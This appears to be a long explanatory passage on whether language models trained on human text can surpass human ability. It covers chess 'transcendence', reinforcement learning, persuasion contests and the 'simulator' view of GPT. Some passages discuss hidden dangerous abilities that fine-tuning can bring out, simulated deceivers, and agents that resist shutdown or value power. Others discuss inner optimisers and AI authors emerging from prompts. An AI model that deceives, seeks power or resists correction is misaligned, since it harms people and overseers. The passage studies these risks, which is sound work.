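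Christiano also asked how a model acquires its most useful thinking, which can't be determined from the loss. A user who wants to know how a news story will turn out can ask the model to predict the outcome directly, or to predict how a person would reason about it step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people. Christiano thought this copying was the most useful way to apply models to most paid work. He expected it to matter little in the limit, but he also expected AI to transform the world long before then, so he treated the balance between copying and direct prediction as a question for experiment. Although the loss allows models to exceed human ability, people who believed in a ceiling may have been partly right about where the models of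 2023 got their abilities.

Those abilities were weaker than people's in some ways and stronger in others, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a different "shape". GPT-4 was much less accurate at a counting task when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100, an inconsistency that people would not show. But Gemini 1.5, a Google model, learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt, a task that might take a person several weeks. Kulveit likewise called GPT-4 superhuman in breadth, because it models the writing of all humanity, although it needs more examples than a person to learn a pattern. A model that only equalled each specialist in their own field would know more than any individual, so it could be above human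 level compared with one person and still be bounded by the abilities of humanity as a whole.

### Ability that the output does not show

A model can also learn more than its writing shows. The table traces two kinds of text from the training objective to the output.

| | Products of two 300-digit primes | A myth that one writer in ten believes |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss rewards in the limit | Finding the primes | Giving the myth a 10% probability, or more where the text suggests a believer |
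| What a finite model learns | How such a list looks | Roughly the right proportions, and perhaps which answer is the myth |
| What sampling displays | A plausible list with wrong factors | The myth, about one time in ten |

A disagreement about chess in the comments on Yudkowsky's post shows how a model's ability could stay hidden. The commenter titotal argued that a GPT trained on every human game and no computer games would become very good at predicting Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years. The chess engine Stockfish would still crush it, because the GPT would be trained to play like people rather than to win. Tom Shlomi replied that some game records give the winner before the moves. He argued that a good enough predictor trained on such records could play at a superhuman level if the user first wrote that White wins.

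Suppose that in some position strong players choose move A 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose move B 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Overall they win 54% of the games. If a model has learned these proportions exactly and the record begins by announcing a win, the probability of B is

$$P(B \mid \text{win}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.54} \approx 0.17$$

The model still plays A five times out of six, so titotal was right that its play stays close to human habits. But the announcement raised the probability of B from 10% to 17% and lowered that of A from 90% to 83%. Comparing the probabilities before and after the announcement shows that B is the better move, though the model's play barely reflects this.

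Linguists have long distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) applies this distinction to language models, treating the probabilities a model gives to text as its competence and its responses to prompts as its performance.

Sutskever hoped a more ambitious prompt would work, one asking what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He thought a good enough network could extrapolate from ordinary people "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* similarly imagined a prompt that announces a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and wondered if the model might go on to write a valid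 proof. The training loss doesn't measure how a model responds to such prompts, because no text of that kind occurred in training. The model might instead write what people imagine a genius would say, as a novelist does.

Post-training is a more dependable way to bring out hidden ability. After comparing GPT to an image classifier, Finnveden added that modelling the internet could still give a network superhuman ability that its output didn't show. Reinforcement learning on a particular task, he wrote, could then teach the network to use that ability. Samuel Bowman similarly argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that models can exceed people, partly because they train on far more text than anyone could read and partly because preference training doesn't depend on human demonstrations.

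A model's ordinary output is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. A base model that writes computer viruses about as well as an average hobbyist may know much more than it shows, as in Cotra's example of medical advice. If so, anyone with a copy of its parameters might be able to bring out that knowledge by training it on a few thousand examples. To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer has to try training the model towards it. Such training can't bring out every ability, since a few thousand examples will not teach a model to factor products of 300-digit primes if pretraining did not. Finnveden also mentioned a worse possibility, in which pretraining produces an inner optimiser whose goals lead it to use its hidden abilities in ways that people wouldn't, without anyone bringing them out.

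Longer reinforcement learning can teach a model skills it never had, as it did for AlphaZero. The argument that human ability limits a model applied only to models that learn from human text alone. One LessWrong user, reviewing the debate over *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, called the question of what such a model could do "academic in 2024", because developers were by then also using synthetic data, RLHF and other training methods.

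## Have models trained on human text surpassed the people who wrote it?

Next-token prediction allows a model to become better than people, but only direct comparisons with people can show whether any model has. If a base model outperforms people, that is evidence about pretraining, because the model has been trained only to predict text. A chatbot's advantage may come partly from post-training, which did not reward it for imitating people.

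### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared people with models at guessing the next token of web text. Participants used a website that showed them the correct token after each guess. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% accuracy. GPT-3 reached 56% on the same data, and an open model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

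Part of the gap comes from the game's use of tokens, which split text in odd places that the players had not studied. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Memorisation probably does not explain the rest, since the open models were about as accurate on text held back from their training as on text they had trained on.

Measuring people's loss directly would require them to give a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, which is impractical. In a second game, 54 people saw two candidates at a time, the real next token and one from the smallest GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be real. The team used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate people's loss, which was higher than the smallest GPT-2's. This estimate is rougher than the accuracy scores because the players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found the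 scoring hard to understand.

A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, so GPT-2 can beat people at predicting the next word and still write worse than they do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge than people do, and that a model can predict well and still plan poorly. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* estimates that a model can train on over 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adolescence. The contests therefore show that an imitator of people can beat them at something, but people who believed in a ceiling were mostly thinking of skills that people practise.

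### Chess players and majority votes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested one of those skills. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, on chess games from lichess.org by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. They measured each model's strength over 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

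At a temperature of 0.001, which amounts to always playing the most probable move, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. A player with a 450-point advantage should score about 93% of the points, so the model limited to 1000 was far stronger than any player in its training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the best players in its data.

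The loss trains a model to match how often the players choose each move. If the model samples from those proportions unchanged, it plays like a different random player on every move. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a mixture cannot beat the best player in it, provided that everyone contributes equally in every situation. A low temperature makes the most common move more likely, which works like a majority vote.

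Suppose that a position offers two sensible moves and that each player finds the better one 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. A majority of three players is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A majority of five is right 84% of the time. The table also shows two cases in which voting helps less or does harm.

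| Voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 70% of the time, but one position in five fools everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

If most people would choose the wrong one of two options, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than one person chosen at random, and adding voters does not correct a mistake that everyone makes. Popular myths are mistakes of this kind, so a model that always gives the web's most common answer may repeat a myth more reliably than a model that samples from the web's answers.

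When a question has many possible wrong answers, the most common answer can be right even if most people are wrong, because their mistakes are spread across different answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but their mistakes differed, 100 experts were enough for the model to get more than 80% right. They also found that a model can overcome shared misconceptions if experts write mostly about what they know, as lawyers write more about law than other people do, because more of the text on each subject then comes from people who understand it. The model could then be highly accurate even though each expert knew only a fraction of the facts.

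The chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating. Zhang's team suspects that these players were too alike, and found that players' choices varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They thought of a 1000-rated player as a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but did not think of a 1500-rated player as a 2000-rated player who does the same. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and their measurement covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, so it misses most of the middle of the game. The explanation does fit how a majority vote works, since a vote can remove players' individual mistakes but not the ones they share. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, with large gains in a few positions. A player who stops blundering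 in those positions wins many more games without any new ideas. Zhang's team warns that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Rewarding the right answer

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, owe much of their skill in mathematics and programming to a kind of post-training that does not copy solutions at all. The developer gives the model a problem and has it write several attempts, often eight. A program then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is computer code, and awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. The goal is the highest average award:

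$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The pretraining loss compared the model's probabilities with the proportions in human writing, but this formula doesn't include those proportions. An attempt that no person would write gets the same reward as a textbook solution if its answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the advantage as being able to train a model on tasks where nobody can easily demonstrate the right path but a program can check the result. In RLHF, by contrast, the score comes from a person's opinion or a prediction of it. When a program checks the results, people still supply the problems, and the model's first attempts come from what it learned in pretraining.

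That starting point led Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, to ask whether this training adds ability or only draws it out. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

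$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and further training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mainly with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when given one attempt at a problem, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. To check whether lucky guesses explained this result, the team read the base model's successful attempts at 25 very hard problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They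 concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

Other researchers have since found exceptions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that, on a mathematics competition, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested, though it also attributes most gains in mathematics to exploiting what the base model had learned. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when pretraining had covered a task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Yue's team had tested mathematics and code, which are plentiful on the web, so reinforcement learning had the least to add in those subjects.

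Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that totals like Yue's hide real gains. A fair number of the problems that a base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed on all eight attempts, it outperformed the base model on difficult tests even at 256 attempts. There is still strong evidence that training draws out abilities the base model already has. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model newly solved 29 school problems after training, but its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly. On present evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable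 and sometimes adds new ones.

### Two contests in persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared post-trained models with skilled people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. No individual persuader's estimated effect was above the AI average.

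The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of accurate ones.

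In the other contest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues did not run this contest with Claude limited to human speed, so it is unclear how much of its lead came from writing faster.

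Both results apply to typed conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The tie at human speed is close to what we would expect of a single message if training on human text limited models to human ability. Even if that limit were firm, the lead at full speed could still come from the system's speed.

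### The forecast and the claim about pretraining

Between 2019 and 2023, people who spoke of a ceiling often predicted that future GPTs would level off near human ability, and also made a narrower claim about learning from human text alone. The prediction has failed for at least one skill that people train for years to master, persuasion. But the systems that beat the debaters were not pure imitators, because they had also had post-training. Post-training also changes an assistant's manner, and Hackenburg's experiments cannot separate its effect on persuasion from that of pretraining.

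Models trained only to predict have surpassed people in more limited ways. Two of the three chess models became stronger than every player in their training data, which refutes the strictest version of the narrower claim. But many people play better than 1500, and those two models improved on their training data by avoiding mistakes. No result here shows a base model doing something that the best people cannot, apart from guessing tokens.

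Research on reinforcement learning makes the narrower claim harder to defend. If such training mostly draws out abilities the model learned in pretraining, pretraining deserves some of the credit when a reasoning model outdoes people. Researchers could test this by giving a base model thousands of attempts at problems that human experts fail to solve but whose solutions a program can check.

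## What does it mean to call GPT a simulator?

Regular users of GPT-3 knew that it could seem brilliant or hopeless depending on the text that came before a question. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, offered an explanation in the LessWrong essay "Simulators". Janus proposed that GPT is a simulator, a system that generates characters and events, called simulacra, by continuing text. On this view, a simulacrum can have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none of its own.

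### Branching stories

A school friend introduced Janus to GPT-3 in 2020. Janus first used it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on the model, and spent hundreds of hours with it, according to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, which introduces a bound collection of Janus's posts. Janus later built Loom, a program that generates several continuations of a text and lets the user choose which to extend. Because a base model can continue the same opening in many ways, this produces a tree of possible stories. For this reason, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) called language models "multiverse generators" in *Multiversal views on language models* and tested a writing tool based on the idea.

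Janus also learned to write prompts in which a good answer was the natural continuation. GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers much better if the prompt looked like a page of a Python tutorial demonstrating the sorting function. Such a prompt makes a correctly sorted list the most likely next line, without teaching the model to sort.

### Why the older categories did not fit

Before GPT, alignment writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted possible AI systems into a few types, and machine-learning researchers had added another, the behaviour clone. Janus considered each type in turn.

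| Type | What it is built to do | Why Janus thought GPT did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Pursue a goal | GPT can write characters with opposite goals in the same scene |
| Oracle | Give true answers | Training rewards realistic text, including realistic mistakes |
| Genie | Carry out commands | Obeying an instruction is only one of many patterns in human text |
| Tool | Do one particular task | Nobody trained GPT for the tasks that people use it for |
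| Behaviour clone | Copy a demonstrator | Most prompts describe situations that no demonstrator was ever in |

Some people still called GPT an agent, saying that its goal is to predict text. Janus replied that an agent with this goal would steer conversations towards predictable text, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. Pretraining does not reward any of this, because it never samples the model's output, and the model's predictions do not change the text that comes next.

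Janus contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. One picture-making network always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the network could avoid them because its training didn't fix what each picture had to show. A text generator trained in this way might steer conversations away from subjects that would expose it as a machine, and Janus was willing to call such a system an agent that wants to play its role well.

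Treating GPT as an oracle led researchers to underrate it. They gave GPT-3 lists of questions and took the score as a measure of what it knew. The blogger nostalgebraist compared this to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only its score on an IQ test it took while drunk and playing eight games of chess.

Behaviour cloning comes closest to describing GPT because it has the same formula as pretraining, and Janus agreed that GPT is a behaviour clone in this sense. But people usually picture a clone of one person, whereas a user can combine ordinary words to describe a situation that nobody has written about, and GPT will continue it. The prompt also grows with every token, so the character GPT is simulating can change partway through the text.

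Janus also objected that "cloning" suggests a copy no better than its demonstrators, and cited the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to play games by predicting recorded play. Janus wrote that it matched the best systems of its kind after training on random play. A researcher who had run the experiment replied in the comments that the network performed only 4% as well after training on random play as after training on expert play. The example therefore doesn't support the objection, but two chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained did later outplay everyone in their training data.

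### The laws and the things that obey them

A physicist who knows the state of a system and the laws of physics can calculate the next state, then the one after that. Janus compared sampling from GPT to this procedure. The state is the text so far, and the law is the trained network, which gives the probabilities from which a program draws the next token:

$$x_{t+1} \sim q(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

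Pretraining aims to match the probabilities with which real texts continue, and Janus called this the simulation objective. As the loss falls, generated text should therefore become harder to tell apart from the training text.

Calling GPT a simulator is mainly useful for separating the network from the characters it produces, as we separate the laws of physics from the things they govern. When a pupil fails a test, we say the pupil failed, not the laws of physics, because another pupil can pass under the same laws. Janus thought that people confuse the network with a character when they say "GPT got the question wrong", because a different prompt might have produced a character who got it right. Likewise, "Is GPT an agent?" has one answer for the network and another for the detective in a story that the network is writing.

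As Janus acknowledged, the analogy with physics is loose because physics acts on a complete world, while GPT has at most some pages of text and fills in other details when they are needed. GPT's law is also only an approximation. When a reader typed in the opening moves of a chess game, GPT-3 continued with sensible moves for a while and then wrote strings that looked like chess notation but were not legal moves.

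### Any goal, at any level of skill

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Janus added the assumption that such agents can be predicted, and derived the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose only objective is prediction can simulate an agent with any goal, whether the agent pursues it well or badly. The only limit is that the agent cannot be more skilled than the model's power allows. For example, a model that predicts chess games very well can write the moves of a grandmaster, a beginner, or a father who is trying to lose to his daughter.

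A falling loss therefore need not make the network, or the characters it writes, any more single-minded. Janus gave several reasons why the training text itself doesn't push in that direction. People seldom pursue their goals in the best way, and different writers want incompatible things. Some tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, report a fact about the world and serve nobody's goal. When the next token is uncertain, the loss also rewards a spread of probabilities, whereas a system that maximises some score has no reason to become more random when it is unsure. Janus said that the thesis applies only to a model that really has prediction as its objective.

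### One question in two places

Suppose someone on a web forum asks whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and a base model has to write the next reply. The model has no fixed opinion to report on this reading. Its answer depends on who is probably writing:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{right} \mid w)$$

Here $w$ is the kind of writer. Suppose that, based on the thread, the model assigns a 90% probability to an ordinary poster and 10% to a doctor. If posters are right 40% of the time and doctors 95%, the model's reply is right 46% of the time. If adding a line that introduces the next reply as a rheumatologist's raises the probability of a doctor to 95%, the same model is right 92% of the time.

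An agent trying to answer correctly would give its best answer both times, since the added line contains no information about knuckles. The simulator reading predicts the difference. It also predicts that a prompt suggesting the writer is a crank should push accuracy below the forum's 46%, and that a larger model should come closer to 46% in the forum thread, even if it could answer correctly with a different prompt.

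*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses a real version of this test, from *TruthfulQA*. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-3 answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any facts about the questions. The results are good evidence that GPT-3 does not always try to answer correctly, but they are no evidence against its being an agent that wants only to predict text well, since such an agent would also write like a conspiracy theorist when that fit the text. To tell that agent from a simulator, researchers would need a case in which the model could make its later predictions easier by steering the text.

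Even Professor Smith got 42% of the questions wrong. A better author in the prompt can only bring out what the model has learned.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a similar view independently of alignment theory. He argued that a model that predicts text sometimes internally infers the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences cause what it writes next.

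Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed a different set, and a third from authors who believed both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on the articles without identifying their authors. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an author of the first kind and 33% with one of the second, while 36% mixed the two sets. Most of the articles were therefore internally consistent, even though the network's output as a whole was not.

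A probe that read the network's internal numbers at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a perfect reasoner would do no better. An author who believes both sets draws all five statements from the same set once in 16 times, and only those cases are misleading:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{15}{16} \approx 0.98$$

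Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for articles of the first kind, and 89% of what it wrote then fitted that kind of author. He cited a similar result from 2017, when OpenAI researchers trained a network on a larger dataset of 82 million Amazon reviews and one of its internal numbers came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that number at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

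Unlike "Simulators", these experiments offer a way to check whether a simulacrum's attitudes exist as a distinct state inside the network. They also answer part of the stochastic-parrot critique, because the contradictory encyclopedia resembles the unreliable web text that Bender and colleagues had in mind. But Andreas studied simple attitudes in small networks, and he stressed that current models capture only narrow slices of an author's mind. In an OpenAI model's completion of one of his prompts, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but her mother always made it for her as a child, a contradiction that an author with consistent beliefs would not write.

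### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds brought Janus's vocabulary into academic research, and *Nature* published a version later that year. They wanted to describe chatbots in everyday words without implying that chatbots have human minds, so they described a dialogue system as playing a role, like an improvising performer.

Shanahan and colleagues' best example is a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and answers a person's yes-or-no questions. When the person finally asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Unlike a human player who chooses an object at the start, the chatbot never settled on one, so every object consistent with its answers remained possible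 until the end. Shanahan and colleagues say a conversation likewise leaves open a range of characters, which they call a superposition of simulacra, and each reply rules some out.

They used the idea to sort false statements by how a model behaves when people sample it repeatedly. A model that is making things up gives widely varying answers. A model that plays an honest character with outdated knowledge gives the same wrong answer each time, for example naming France as football world champions after Argentina's victory in December 2022. A model that plays a deceiver may also be consistent with any one listener, but its story changes from one listener to another. A simulated car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so an investigator could expose it by playing both buyers.

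The test for deception is the weakest of these, because an honest speaker also tells different people different things, and a competent deceiver might notice that the two buyers are the same investigator. Still, the tests improve on Janus's essay, which gave readers a way to think about prompts but few procedures for checking a particular answer.

### A simulator without goals

The simulator view described a powerful system without the goals of its own that many alignment researchers feared. Shanahan and colleagues held that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". They argued that users who provoke a chatbot into making threats have found a disagreeable character that the training text makes possible, not the model's true self. In January 2023 Scott Alexander illustrated the point on Astral Codex Ten. A person who had to predict the text of an old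 manuscript at Oxford might phone the librarian. GPT doesn't do this, although it could probably explain how to make the call.

Janus also saw practical advantages. GPT does nothing to preserve a character it is writing when the scene ends, and users can change the character's aims by changing the text. A system that pursued its own goals would resist being shut down or having those goals changed. Some researchers began to plan how to get useful work out of such a predictor.

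Janus thought GPT could still be dangerous. A simulator affects the world, usefully or dangerously, through its simulacra, and the prediction orthogonality thesis allows for simulacra with terrible goals. Janus cited another LessWrong writer's point that a model's output can have the same effects as a lethal agent's actions even if the model doesn't care about the consequences. Shanahan's team similarly argued that if a model can send email or use a bank account, a user who loses real money to it gains little from learning that it was only playing a thief. They added that the training text includes films about machines that turn on people to survive, so a prompt could lead a model to play such a machine.

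Alexander suggested several things this could mean for safety. Future superintelligent systems may be too different from GPT for the idea to matter. A pure simulator may be harmless, while one that developers have trained to play a single agent has the usual dangers of agents, since a character devoted to helping people might help those who don't want it. Agents may also appear unintentionally. If someone asks for the best possible way to obtain paperclips, the literal answer may require working out what a machine obsessed with paperclips would do, and that answer might be a program for the user to run. Alexander was not sure that thinking about simulators gives any more insight into alignment than thinking about agents directly.

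### Does "simulation" claim too much?

A reviewer on LessWrong wrote that the essay's core thesis was wrong and had led many readers to confident mistakes. He argued that simulating something means working it forward from one moment to the next, and that GPT-4 cannot solve many of its problems this way. One example is Yudkowsky's case of a hash followed by the text it was computed from. The person who posted it started with the text, so re-enacting their steps does not help a model that sees the hash first.

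Defenders answered that the simulation is in the sampled text, which unfolds step by step, and that the network may calculate each step in any way. One of them compared two kinds of weather forecast. National weather services divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate the physics between them. DeepMind's GraphCast also produces a sequence of weather maps, but it learned from past weather and predicts the next state directly, with far less computing power and without reproducing the physical process.

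This defence fits most of "Simulators", where the state is the text. It fits less well where Janus says a predictor learns the structure of the universe behind the text, so the reviewer's reading had some basis. Janus later said the essay mostly makes obvious and uncontroversial points, and that people who find it controversial have mostly misunderstood it.

Another critic complained that the idea explains nothing, because whatever GPT-4 writes, someone can say it was simulating a person who would write that. The complaint is fair when people name the character only after seeing the output. It is weaker when an experimenter chooses the character in advance, as with the Professor Smith prompt, because the experimenter's prediction can then turn out wrong.

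### What training actually produces

"Simulators" describes a network that has learned its training objective. Janus listed as an open problem the possibility that a network learns something else. One commenter went further and said that experiments are needed to find out what kind of system next-token training produces, and that the answer might differ between models.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* shows that pretraining does not make a model fully myopic, or concerned only with the next token. Pretraining never rewards a prediction for its effects on the text that follows, which removes one reason for a model to seek power. But a GPT's calculation at each token can use the results of its calculations at earlier tokens, and training adjusts the earlier ones to be useful later. A model may therefore give up a little accuracy on the next token to predict later tokens better. It may also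 think ahead to predict the next token, for example when it guesses a chess player's next move. And if the training text contains agents who seek power, a model can learn to value power for its own sake, even without being rewarded for the consequences of its predictions.

Claims about a model's training objective easily turn into claims about the model itself, as they did in Alexander's writing. In January 2023 he wrote that GPT "can only simulate". He later argued on Astral Codex Ten that next-token prediction is an AI's job and not its species. The same argument applies to simulation. Training a network to continue text does not limit it to one way of doing so, and a network that usually writes as a character may have learned some habits that it keeps whichever character it writes as.

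### From base models to chatbots

Janus wrote the essay after using GPT-3 for a long time, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Alexander at first assumed that ChatGPT had stopped being a simulator and become something like an oracle or a genie. A remark by nostalgebraist led him to think that ChatGPT simulates a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If trainers had rewarded it for claiming to be Darth Vader, it would do so as readily as it now claims to be a machine-learning model.

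Whether post-training leaves the simulator intact depends partly on how hard developers push. In the comments on "Simulators", Janus pointed to a mathematical result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for a response, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

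$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this has the same form as updating the base model's probabilities on a piece of evidence, such as a line about a rheumatologist, so the trained model is still a simulator that has received a kind of prompt. But Janus noted that Anthropic had used a $\beta$ of about 0.001, which amounts to updating on the same evidence a thousand times. If one response scores 0.005 higher than another, its relative probability rises by half a percent with $\beta = 1$, but is multiplied by about 148 with $\beta = 0.001$. In practice developers stop training long before it reaches this optimum, so the formula shows which way training pushes a model, not how far any particular chatbot has moved.

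Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down" after reinforcement learning. Janus's experience partly supported this warning. According to the preface to the collected posts, RLHF upset some of the old frameworks because it rewarded models for acting as one stable personality, and Janus went "back to the drawing board" and began studying the personalities and welfare of chat models. The preface still recommends the early essays because a chatbot gets most of its knowledge from pretraining.

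Later writers have kept parts of the simulator view. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) still describes a language model as a superposition of simulacra, though it allows that the default character may be a helpful assistant. Anthropic credited both Andreas and Janus in 2026 when it described the personas that a model learns in pretraining. A heavily trained chatbot plays the same character in nearly every conversation, and that character may have tools it can use to act, so a dangerous goal would do much the same harm whether it belonged to the character or the network.

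## Could a predictor of human authors safely be put to work?

GPT-3 answered more truthfully when the prompt attributed its answers to a careful professor. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed using the same effect to get much stronger models to do much harder work, such as AI alignment research. Their plan treats a language model as a predictor of text, and users look for a prompt whose most likely continuation is useful work by a capable, well-meaning human. Hubinger's team considered this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, but devoted much of the paper to ways it could end in disaster.

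### A prompt as evidence about the world

The plan compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next. The camera is the whole process that turns events into web pages and then into training text. A prompt is evidence that this camera has recorded a particular text. An ideal predictor infers which states of the world could have produced that text and uses them to predict what comes next.

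Suppose the prompt reports that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family. If it had information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead. Users can supply only text, so they can write news reports from which the predictor would probably infer that nobody has built a dangerous AI, but they cannot specify this as a fact.

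Hubinger's team tried the idea on a post-trained version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the team presented the document as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution but contained none. The prompt had made the imagined author more ambitious, but there was no sign of better research.

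A predictor could in principle write as a researcher who never existed, such as one who has had a long run of their best working days. Users might also ask it for a paper dated 2050, but it may then predict fiction about 2050 by a present-day writer. In one test, an earlier GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles fake when they were dated after 2022, though it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the researchers who ran the test drew only a weak conclusion from it. They suggested labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a model could learn to treat a future date in the label as the date of writing.

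### When the likeliest author is an AI

Unusually good work is also evidence about who produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess would most likely have come from top human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer program by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues feared that a model prompted for brilliant research would likewise predict text by an AI author.

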